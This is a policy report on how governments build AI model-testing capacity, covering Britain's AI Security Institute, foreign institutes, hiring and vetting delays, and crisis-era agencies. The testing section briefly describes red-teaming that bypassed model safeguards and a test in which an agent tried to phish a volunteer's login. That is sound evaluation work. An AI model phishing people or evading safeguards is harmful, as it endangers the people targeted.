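The taskforce also borrowed expertise that other organisations had spent years developing. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Trail of Bits, a security company, brought experience of attacking and defending computer systems. The taskforce had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, and the institute had more than 20 by February 2024. Counting from April 2023 therefore understates how long the expertise took to build. A government would need longer to prepare tests for a danger that no outside organisation was studying, because it would have to develop the expertise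 itself.

In early September the taskforce had eight weeks before the summit to prepare demonstrations of misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The short deadline limited what the team could show. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later explained that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field, and that the purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research". At the summit, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, an agreement the institute could use afterwards.

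The institute had all these advantages at once, so its case alone cannot show how much time each one saved. The time saved by not waiting for a statute is the easiest to see, since Britain has yet to pass one for the institute. Hiring jumped before the summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered too, although Hogarth says the team deliberately used the following months to consolidate.

### How testing capacity is built

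Testing for dangerous capabilities starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause a particular harm, what steps they would have to take and where an AI model could help. Experts at Trail of Bits divided cyber-attacks into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a weakness in software or smuggling out data. They then scored language models on each task against expert performance, and concluded that the models of 2023 might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. The scores were based on the Trail of Bits experts' judgement, since nobody had measured how novices did without a model's help.

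The next step is to turn the threat model into a *task suite*, a set of tests that staff can run on each model. The simplest tests are question sets that a computer can mark. In one, the institute's researchers gave 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent. Such tests are quick but shallow, so the institute uses them to decide where its specialists should look more closely.

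In other tasks, testers give an AI agent a goal and tools and let it work on its own. In a METR example shown at the summit, an agent had to steal a student volunteer's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. By seeing where an agent gets stuck, testers learn which missing skill to check for in the next model.

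*Red-teaming* adds human attackers, who try to get past a model's safeguards or get dangerous help from it. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute broke one model's safeguards immediately with basic prompts, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Safeguards have since improved, but two years later every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

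As the number of tests grew, the institute needed a common way to run them. Its engineers wrote Inspect, a software library for running the same evaluations on different models, and released it for free in May 2024. In November they added dozens of ready-made evaluations. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes now use Inspect, so they can run many tests without first writing their own software.

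A *human uplift study* comes closer to the question governments care about, which is whether a model makes a person more dangerous. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only existing tools, such as web search, and compare how many in each complete a potentially harmful task:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 20 of 100 novices succeed using web search and 35 of another 100 succeed with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A high score on a question set does not measure uplift, because the answers may already be online or the novices may fail at a step the questions did not cover. But uplift studies take longer than marking a model's answers, because they need many volunteers and a safe substitute for the harmful task.

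The institute also needed access to the models to test them before release. The companies promised this access in June 2023, but the taskforce was still working out the arrangements with them in late October. The institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests, and some tests draw on national security secrets that only a government can use.

The next table counts calendar months from Hogarth's arrival to the first result with a known date.

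| Part of the testing capacity | First dated result | Months since June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Findings ready for the summit, November 2023 | 5 |
| Access before release | Tests under way by 5 February 2024 | 8 at most |
| Task suites | First published results, May 2024 | 11 |
| Inspect | Public release, May 2024 | 11 |
| Human uplift studies | Under way by November 2024 | 17 at most |
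| Record of trends | First public analysis, after two years of testing | About 30 |

In February 2024, running uplift studies was still only an aim for the institute. It also lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models partly by how much computing power had gone into training them. By November, Ilott and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, described uplift studies in *Our First Year* as part of its regular work. They also reported that the test suites had taken thousands of hours to build and that staff could now run several testing exercises at once.

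The record of trends took longest because the AI Security Institute had to wait for new models to test, and more staff in 2023 could not have shortened the wait. In late 2023 the best models completed 9 per cent of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. About two years later they completed 50 per cent, and in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years' experience. Researchers can fill in some of the record later by testing old models, as they did with the microbiology questions, but a government that wants to know whether progress is speeding up still benefits from measuring early.

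### What the institute still cannot do

According to its founding paper, the institute "is not a regulator" and has no responsibility for decisions to release a model. It also does not certify models as safe.

In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed. No such law existed by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still lacked any legal framework for frontier AI safety. It warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee that companies would disclose incidents, or act when the institute judged a model more dangerous than they did.

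Ministers have sought narrower powers in the meantime. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ministers planned changes to existing legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. The clause they tabled for the cyber security bill may give the state some access to foreign companies' models, but it would not provide the general legal basis promised in 2024.

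A White House request interrupted the institute's early access in September 2026. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico story cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on 22 September. Access returned after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), too late for the institute to test those models before their release. A senior American official told Politico that reviewing models first was the policy for "every new frontier model", so the institute's access could be interrupted again.

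A British statute could require companies that sell in Britain to provide their models, but a company under pressure from Washington might release a model in Britain late or not at all. The additional £120 million cannot secure access either, though it can pay for the staff and equipment to test a model faster once it arrives.

### Doubts about its role and accountability

Members of Parliament also criticised the institute in 2026 for how it handled their request to question it. In July the Commons Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called, asked for a meeting as part of an inquiry into AI and work. On 7 September its chair, Liam Byrne, told the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and had then proposed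 a date in a parliamentary recess (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

This may have been poor scheduling rather than evasion, and the committee called the institute's work "invaluable" in its November report. But the complaint points to a drawback of building the institute without a statute. Ministers answer to Parliament for the institute, but it has no statutory duty to report there. It also withholds some test results because they contain sensitive material. Members therefore depend on meetings of this kind to judge whether the institute is good value for public money.

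Calls for regulation have led others to question the institute's purpose. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether it was still fit for purpose and described its position as delicate. Companies may share less with the institute if it starts to act like a regulator, but if it doesn't, it may discover a danger and be unable to make a company respond.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the government's emphasis on expertise in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created an inspectorate, starting with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The history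 supports his point about expertise, but the institute's experts, unlike the factory inspectors, have no law to enforce.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri offer a different defence. They call the institute highly effective because its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities and it has drawn skilled people into government. Since it can no longer count on early access to models, they want it to do more work that doesn't require such access. It could help British companies that test AI systems by developing Inspect into an industry standard and setting requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also research ways to verify developers' claims and to identify and trace AI agents.

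They acknowledge that supporting an industry would go beyond the institute's current remit and that too many new tasks could overstretch its technical staff. The work would still be useful if Washington interrupted access again, but ministers would learn little from it about what the next unreleased model can do. The government founded the institute to avoid being surprised by such models.

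## AI safety institutes in other countries

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that seven jurisdictions had an AI safety institute or a very similar body by October 2024. Some institutes opened sooner after their announcement than Britain's did, but an institute could open with little more than a name, a director and a few borrowed staff.

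The tables below cover seven countries other than Britain. Many of the figures come from Araujo and colleagues; from *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a 2024 survey by the Washington think tank CSIS; and from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a set of 2026 slides from Japan's Cabinet Office. A joint exercise is a test that several institutes ran together.

| Country | Announced | Opened | First head | First published test |
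|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 2023 | Early 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly, February 2024 | November 2024, with Britain |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Akiko Murakami, February 2024 | By 2025, in a joint exercise |
| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Unclear | By 2025, in a joint exercise |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Kim Myung-joo, November 2024 | By 2025, in a joint exercise |
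| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | Lam Kwok Yan, already in post | November 2024, in a joint exercise |
| France | May 2024 | January 2025 | None, as two government offices steer it | By 2025, in a joint exercise |
| India | January 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | None known |

| Country | Legal basis and host | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President's direction, inside NIST | About a dozen (2024) | $10 million (2024–25) |
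| Japan | Prime minister's instruction, inside a government technology agency, IPA | 31, including people with other jobs (2026) | ¥380 million, about $2.5 million (2024 supplementary budget) |
| Canada | Government decision, with research run through the institute CIFAR | Unclear | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | Inside ETRI, a state-funded research institute | More than 30 | Unclear |
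| Singapore | New role for the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Unclear | S$50 million set-up grant (2022) |
| France | Grouping of existing public bodies | Unclear | Unclear |
| India | Network of existing research institutions | Unclear | Unclear |

The South Korean staff figure comes from an anonymous summary, *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, which also gives the institute's yearly budget as 10 to 20 million won. That is at most about $15,000, which can't be right.

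Every government in the tables opened its institute without waiting for a statute. South Korea's institute opened 14 months before the AI Basic Act gave it a legal basis in January 2026.

### The American institute's first year

The United States announced its AI safety institute one day before Britain announced its own. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, the US institute's first task was to turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practical tests and safeguards, and so support rules written by other federal agencies.

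Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute three months after it was announced. Raimondo then appointed the rest of the leadership, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* puts his hiring at 74 days into the institute's setup, but it counts from the director's appointment. He was hired more than five months after the institute was announced.

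OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute test their models before release. In November, 12 months after it was announced, the institute published its first such test, carried out jointly with the British institute on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Britain had taken at most ten months to start testing unreleased models, so the Americans were not much slower, despite a far smaller budget. Working with an experienced British team probably helped.

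### After the change of government

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the institute in January 2025 but did not abolish the institute. The next month Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for", after reports that the government would dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. The institute survived, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to the think tank IFP.

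By March 2026 the centre listed the spread of American AI at home and abroad among its focus areas, along with tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST (2026)). It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

The centre, which began by doing preparatory work for federal rules, still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. But it must now also "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

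| | Late 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | CAISSI |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly | No permanent head |
| Companies with testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two, Google, Microsoft and xAI |
| Yearly money | $10 million | $10 million |
| Staff | About 12 to 30 | Probably fewer than 70 |
| Publication of test results | Yes | Largely stopped in June 2026 |

CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for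 AI safety are reporting* (2026), reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

The centre has not clearly shrunk, however. It has no published headcount for late 2026, but Transformer reported in July that Britain's institute had more than three times as many staff. If Britain had about 200, the figure in the Japanese slides, the American centre had at most about 66, which could be several times its size in 2024. Christiano still worked there.

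The centre's funding rose and then probably fell back. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 it had about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. That loan has now ended. NIST has asked Congress to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*), which would pay for roughly what IFP calls a "limited" version of the centre. IFP estimates that doing everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million a year.

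The loss of public output is easier to see. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), press reports in June said that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. The senator, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing them. The centre's web page still lists at least one later assessment, of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after those reports. Anyone can download that model, so the centre did not need the developer's consent to test it.

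Transformer also compared the two institutes' findings. In the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for the Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. The measure is imperfect because companies choose what to include and the American centre may report some findings only inside government. Outsiders can no longer check, because the centre rarely publishes.

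The new government therefore inherited a working team but still had to rebuild parts of the institute. The centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new mandate, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It has had to search for a director repeatedly, and it will need to rebuild its public record if it is allowed to publish. The 12 months that the 2024 institute took to publish its first test are a poor guide to how long a later government would need to restore what has been lost.

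A statute would give the institute some protection. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress in October 2024 to write the institute into law by the end of that year. Twenty months later, a House committee advanced a bill to do so (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would authorise $20 million and make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still set its budget every year and the president could choose a director who shared the administration's priorities.

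### Institutes that opened within weeks

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's AI safety institute in December 2023, and it opened about two months later. The government put it inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which already had offices and a payroll, and staffed it largely with people who kept their jobs at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute.

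In April 2026, 26 months after the institute opened, Cabinet Office officials wrote in slides that it had been unable to build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations, which they blamed on a shortage of staff and money. It had written guides for companies on evaluation and red-teaming. A national research institute had made the safety institute's dataset for checking Japanese-language answers, and the company NEC and others had built its automated testing tool under contract.

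Japan opened its institute without the capacity to test models regularly itself, and is now funding that capacity. A supplementary budget provides ¥8.8 billion (nearly $60 million), and ministries are to lend the institute 13 officials. The government wants to double the staff to 60 and then reach 100, while Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has set a target of 200, to match Britain. The roadmap calls for building a test environment first, then running evaluations by the fiscal year that ends in March 2029. On that schedule, Japan could take up to five years from opening the institute to regularly testing models there.

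Singapore opened its institute even faster, by giving the job to its Digital Trust Centre in May 2024. The institute published a test with other institutes six months later, 29 months after the centre was founded in June 2022. Singapore already had researchers working on testing, and by the autumn of 2024 it had red-teamed an advanced model, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

France and India relied less on a central team. The French institute coordinates existing bodies, including the national metrology laboratory and Inria, a computer science institute, without forming a new legal entity. India chose a hub that shares work among universities and other research institutions. Both designs avoid the wait for a new agency, but they make it hard to say when the institute can do its job, since most of the people who would test a model already work for other organizations.

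A country that hires a new team therefore won't necessarily run more tests than one that relabels an old team. Britain and the United States hired specialists and were testing unreleased models within about a year. Singapore got results from an existing centre because it already had suitable researchers. Japan at first had neither new specialists nor suitable existing researchers. An institute's opening date gives almost no indication of which of these situations a country is in.

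### What the institutes have shared

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). Kenya and Australia were members although they had not yet set up institutes, and India was not a member. The United States was the first chair.

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first, in November 2024, used one of Meta's Llama models to compare how teams' methods affected the results. The second covered ten languages, and the third, in 2025, tested AI agents. The exercises were partly practice in testing, since institutes need to know whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from how a team ran the test.

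In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each participant's role in the joint exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part does not by itself enable a country to conduct or repeat an evaluation. The "first published test" milestone in the table is therefore generous to countries that reached it only through a joint exercise.

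The United States did not take part in the third exercise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that American withdrawal has made the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". In December 2025 the members renamed the network the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). It has since published a list of key practices and open questions on evaluation. NIST announced the list, so American involvement has not ended entirely.

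Shared software may have lasted better than shared exercises. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot are both testing toolkits that any institute can use, whatever happens to the network.

There is little sign yet that these toolkits have made later institutes faster overall. South Korea took six months from announcement to opening and Canada seven, about the same as Britain. Japan's institute opened sooner, but before Inspect was public. It later ran into difficulties that a free toolkit could not fully solve, because it still needed engineers, computing power and tests of answers in Japanese.

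Japan's institute also needed access to models. Japan signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, 22 months after announcing the institute. The United States had testing agreements with two companies nine months after announcing its own. Companies decide which governments to work with, so downloading the software does not give a new institute access to their models.

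## Hiring technical experts into government

Governments in Japan and elsewhere are short of people who can test AI models, and hiring is slow even when funding is available. The US government takes 101 days on average to fill a post, and a new employee who needs to see classified material may wait months longer for a security clearance.

### One hire, step by step

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, allows 80 calendar days for an ordinary hire. The table groups the steps in OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*.

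| Stage | What happens | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The manager confirms the need and requests the hire | 2 |
| Job classification | The manager and the personnel office check the job description and choose an assessment | 6 |
| Advertisement | The personnel office posts the vacancy and takes applications | 12 |
| Assessment | The personnel office screens and ranks applicants, and the manager interviews the best | 31 |
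| Offer | The personnel office makes a tentative offer and later a final one | 5 |
| Security | Officials start a background investigation | 10 |
| Start | The new employee completes the paperwork and begins work | 14 |
| Total | | 80 |

Federal agencies have missed the 80-day hiring target for years. FedManager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines* reports that hiring took an average of 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days longer than in 2021, and MeriTalk reports 101 days for 2024. In May 2025 the Trump administration ordered agencies to hire in under 80 days, but OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) still lists cutting the average from 101 days to 80 as a goal for fiscal 2027. These averages cover every kind of federal job, so they only roughly indicate how long it takes to hire an AI researcher.

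The model underestimates how long budget approval can take. The Treasury Department's *Hiring Process Job Aid*, which uses the same timetable, gives a manager one day to confirm a vacancy and get internal approval, including for the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) lists budget allocation delays as a separate problem at the start of the process.

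The EU fills its permanent posts through open competitions. Successful candidates join a reserve list, but a department must then choose to hire them, so passing does not guarantee a job. The Commission can hire temporary contract staff more quickly. In March 2024, soon after creating the AI Office, it advertised for technology specialists on such contracts.

### Waiting for clearance

The ten days OPM allows for security are enough to start a background investigation but not to finish a demanding one. ClearanceJobs (2026) reported that in the last quarter of 2025, a Top Secret clearance took 227 days and a Secret clearance 156. These figures cover contractors' employees and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. If a new civil servant had to wait as long for a Top Secret clearance before starting, the 80-day hire would take 297 days (80 − 10 + 227), or almost ten months.

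Agencies can avoid much of this wait by granting an interim clearance, which lets someone start work before the final decision. The think tank LawAI argues in *US Tech Force* that agencies use interim clearances unevenly, perhaps because they overestimate the risk that the final decision will be negative. It adds that some political appointees have received clearances within weeks or days. The wait therefore depends partly on priority, although speeding up a few clearances is much easier than speeding up all of them.

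Britain's vetting service aims to complete its more routine checks within 25 days and Developed Vetting, a more intrusive check for the most sensitive work, within 95. In April 2022 it met the Developed Vetting target in only 7 per cent of cases, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). By that November it was meeting its targets in 54 per cent of Developed Vetting cases and 36 per cent of routine ones. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the service now consistently met its targets (*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, 2025). Five months later he repeated this but declined to publish detailed times (*Defence*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how long the slowest cases take.

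Faster vetting would not help every expert. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at Britain's AI Security Institute, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that clearance rules can prevent those who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings.

### The American talent surge

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 launched an "AI talent surge" across the federal government. Two fellowship programmes received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related jobs in two weeks, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). By the end of March 2024, five months after the order, the government had hired at least 172 people. Agencies outside the Defense Department planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed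 another 350.

A year after the order, OPM (2024) counted more than 250 AI practitioners who had started work. If the two counts are comparable, hiring slowed from about 34 people a month to about ten. The totals overstate the gain in technical skill, because the task force's count included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters in "AI-enabling" roles.

Most of these people were gone within months of President Trump's return to office, by one former official's estimate. Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* reports that Angelica Quirarte, who had helped recruit about 250 of them, estimated in the spring of 2025 that only about 10 per cent were still in the federal government. Many of the recent hires were much easier to dismiss because they were still on probation in February 2025, as Brookings points out.

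NIST, the parent agency of the American AI safety institute, dismissed fewer people than had been feared. It fired 73 probationary employees in March 2025, none of them technical staff (Axios, 2025). But more than 700 people left NIST over the year, and the agency shrank by 17 per cent, according to *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026). Most of them were not fired, so the early reports of mass firings were a poor guide to how many people NIST would lose.

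### The Tech Force

On 15 December 2025 the Trump administration began its own recruitment drive, the US Tech Force, to hire software engineers and other specialists for up to two years. The administration aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). The table combines later figures from Federal News Network (2026) and FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

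| Date | Calendar months since the launch | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 3 | Just under 10,000 applications |
| May 2026 | 5 | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June 2026 | 6 | About 60 at work |
| 17 November 2026 | 11 | About 500 at work |

In May, about 190 people had been hired but had not started, so counting hires would have greatly overstated the programme's progress. The energy department's chief information officer told a panel in June that bringing in new recruits took a long time. Another official blamed veterans' preference, the advantage agencies must give former members of the armed forces.

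The Tech Force has put people to work about twice as fast as Biden's talent surge did. But LawAI notes that the Tech Force focuses more on modernising old government computer systems than on evaluating advanced AI models, so its 500 engineers can't all be counted as model testers.

### Law, money and pay

The law requires several steps in US federal hiring. An agency has to advertise an ordinary vacancy publicly, and applicants usually have to be US citizens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). But agencies decide how many people to interview and how often. The 80-day timetable is OPM's target, and most of the 101 days is time officials take to carry out the steps, not a waiting period set by statute.

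Other delays come from decisions about budgets and staff numbers. President Trump froze most civilian hiring on his first day back in office and later told agencies to plan on hiring no more than one person for every four who left. Agencies also have to pay for their own Tech Force staff, and LawAI warned that some might struggle to find the money at short notice. In Britain, limits on staff numbers can block a hire even when a department has the money. Emran Mian, the top official at the science and technology department, acknowledged this in a May 2026 letter published by the Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*.

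Government has to compete with private employers on pay, and this is hardest for the experts a testing institute most wants. Tech Force salaries mostly range from about $130,000 to $195,000, which is generous for someone early in a career. But the Biden task force admitted that government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical jobs. Experienced staff at technology companies are often also due shares that they won't receive for several more years, so comparing salaries alone understates what they might give up by leaving.

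Britain's taskforce also struggled to hire experts in 2023, even with the Prime Minister's backing. Its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The taskforce wrote that it could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission", because it was building the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The institute's later growth suggests that this argument persuaded some people.

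British departments can also pay specialists more through a Digital Pay Framework, which 36 organisations had adopted by May 2026. The EU's staff rules tie pay to grade, so the AI Office has little room to outbid a company for a particular researcher.

The Tech Force received almost 10,000 applications for 1,000 places, so it probably fell short more because of slow procedures than because of a lack of applicants. Faster procedures would do less to attract the few researchers who have worked on the most advanced models, since companies can offer them more money and better equipment.

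### Ways round the bottleneck

*Direct-hire authority* lets an agency skip rating and ranking candidates. In OPM's model, screening applicants and issuing the ranked list take up to 16 days, so the authority saves weeks at most, and it doesn't address pay or security clearance. Agencies used it for only about 30 per cent of federal AI vacancies in the first months of the talent surge. Ranking is part of a system that Congress began in 1883 to stop politicians from giving jobs to their supporters, and a team that tests politically sensitive AI models needs that protection more than most.

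Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a similar shortcut, "Class Approvals", which speeds up specialist hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. Wallich thinks ordinary civil service methods, such as hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

Secondments bring in people whom a government could not afford to hire permanently. The Tech Force draws managers from about 30 partner companies, including OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump's Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reported that these managers must take unpaid leave or resign, but do not have to sell their shares. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, thought the government could deal with the ethical issues. That may be true for an engineer who updates a benefits database, but someone who owns shares in an AI company has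 a financial interest in how its models and its rivals' models perform in a government test, so federal conflict-of-interest rules may keep them from the work they know best.

*Fellowships* attract people who would not commit to a government career, but they usually end after a year or two, and selection does not guarantee a job. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which the government discontinued in 2025, about half the finalists over the previous decade never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged some agencies from hiring them. LawAI suggests letting people who finish the Tech Force apply for permanent jobs without competing against the public, so that the government can keep more of them.

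Contractors can fill a gap when a department isn't allowed to add permanent staff, but they take their knowledge with them when the contract ends. They can also cost more than employees. Mian's letter estimated that British departments could save £105.5 million a year by adopting the pay framework and replacing contractors with employees. Contractors also have to wait for clearance, and the American figure of 227 days is for contractors' employees.

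Outside evaluators, such as the non-profits that helped Britain's taskforce in 2023, already have trained staff and working tests, so using them is probably the fastest way to get a first result. But evaluators without clearance cannot use secret information about weapons or hackers, and those who depend on AI companies for access may hesitate to criticise those companies. A government also needs some experts of its own to judge the evaluators' work.

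### Hiring enough people to stand still

An institute has to replace the people who leave before it can grow:

hires needed per year = leaving rate × current staff + planned growth

If a fifth of a 100-person team leaves each year, the team needs 20 hires a year to stay the same size and 50 to grow by 30 people. If the team were made up entirely of fellows on two-year terms, it would need 50 hires a year to stay the same size.

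If each replacement takes 297 days, including a Top Secret clearance, a 100-person team that loses 20% of its staff a year would have about 16 recruitments under way at any time (20 × 297 ÷ 365). At the average hiring time of 101 days, it would have five or six. If it could hire only one person for every four who leave, it would shrink to 85 people after a year and 61 after three.

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If it hired almost nobody in that time, it lost nearly a quarter of its staff. Zhang found that new employees made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce at federal science agencies in 2025. At that rate, an organisation of the laboratory's original size would hire about eight people a year and need 11 years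 to replace the 89, even if nobody else left.

The laboratory's team for checking encryption products cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months by early 2026. David Hawes, who manages the programme, said the team had done this "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that the queue would have been much shorter if those people had stayed. His team works from an established standard and a familiar set of tests. A new AI institute that lost a quarter of its staff would have less to rely on, because much of what its employees know about testing may not be written down yet.

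## Whether a crisis can shorten the work

Governments have sometimes built large institutions quickly after a shock. The table shows three, with completed months counted from the first formal proposal. The proposal was a Senate bill for the airport agency, a Treasury plan for the consumer bureau and a statement by euro-area leaders for the bank supervisor.

| Institution | Proposal | Legal existence | At work | Months to legal existence | Months to work |
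|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | 21 September 2001 | 19 November 2001 | Federal screeners at more than 400 airports, 19 November 2002 | 1 | 13 |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | 17 June 2009 | 21 July 2010 | Takes over its powers, 21 July 2011 | 13 | 25 |
| Euro area's single bank supervisor | 29 June 2012 | 3 November 2013 | European Central Bank (ECB) starts supervising, 4 November 2014 | 16 | 28 |

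### Three institutions founded after shocks

Congress created the TSA 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and gave it a year to replace the airlines' private screeners. The agency met the deadline by recruiting more than 50,000 people. It could do this partly because a recruit needed only about 40 hours of classes and 60 hours of practice at a checkpoint.

The TSA also took over a working system. Security staff transferred from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and from February 2002 the TSA paid the private companies to keep screening while it recruited. In 2000, GAO had already described the main weaknesses of airport screening, including staff turnover of more than 100 per cent a year at many large airports.

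Auditors and officials later found problems that the hurry had caused. By the end of May 2003 the TSA had dismissed more than 1,200 screeners over problems in their background checks. The price of its main recruitment contract rose from $104 million to $741 million in less than a year, and the Pentagon's contract auditors questioned $303 million of it. In September 2003 GAO reported that the TSA still collected little information on how well its screeners detected weapons and explosives. The agency therefore could not show that they were better than the people they had replaced.

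The CFPB, which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance, started more slowly. Congress told the Treasury secretary to pick a starting date within 12 months of the law, or 18 with an extension, and he chose the last day of the 12 months. The bureau inherited consumer laws and some staff from seven agencies. The Federal Reserve funded it, so it did not have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. It announced its first enforcement action, against the bank Capital One, on 18 July 2012, almost two years after the law.

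The bureau lacked a director for its first five months, and government auditors had warned in January 2011 that without one it could not use its new powers over lenders other than banks. Senators blocked a vote, so President Obama appointed Richard Cordray in January 2012 during what he treated as a Senate recess. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out other appointments Obama had made the same day. By then the Senate had confirmed Cordray, and he had formally reaffirmed his earlier decisions. In 2020 the Court ruled that Congress had given the director too much protection from dismissal, so this flaw in the bureau's design took ten years to settle. The bureau's inspector general found in 2014 that it was slow to finish reports on the companies it examined.

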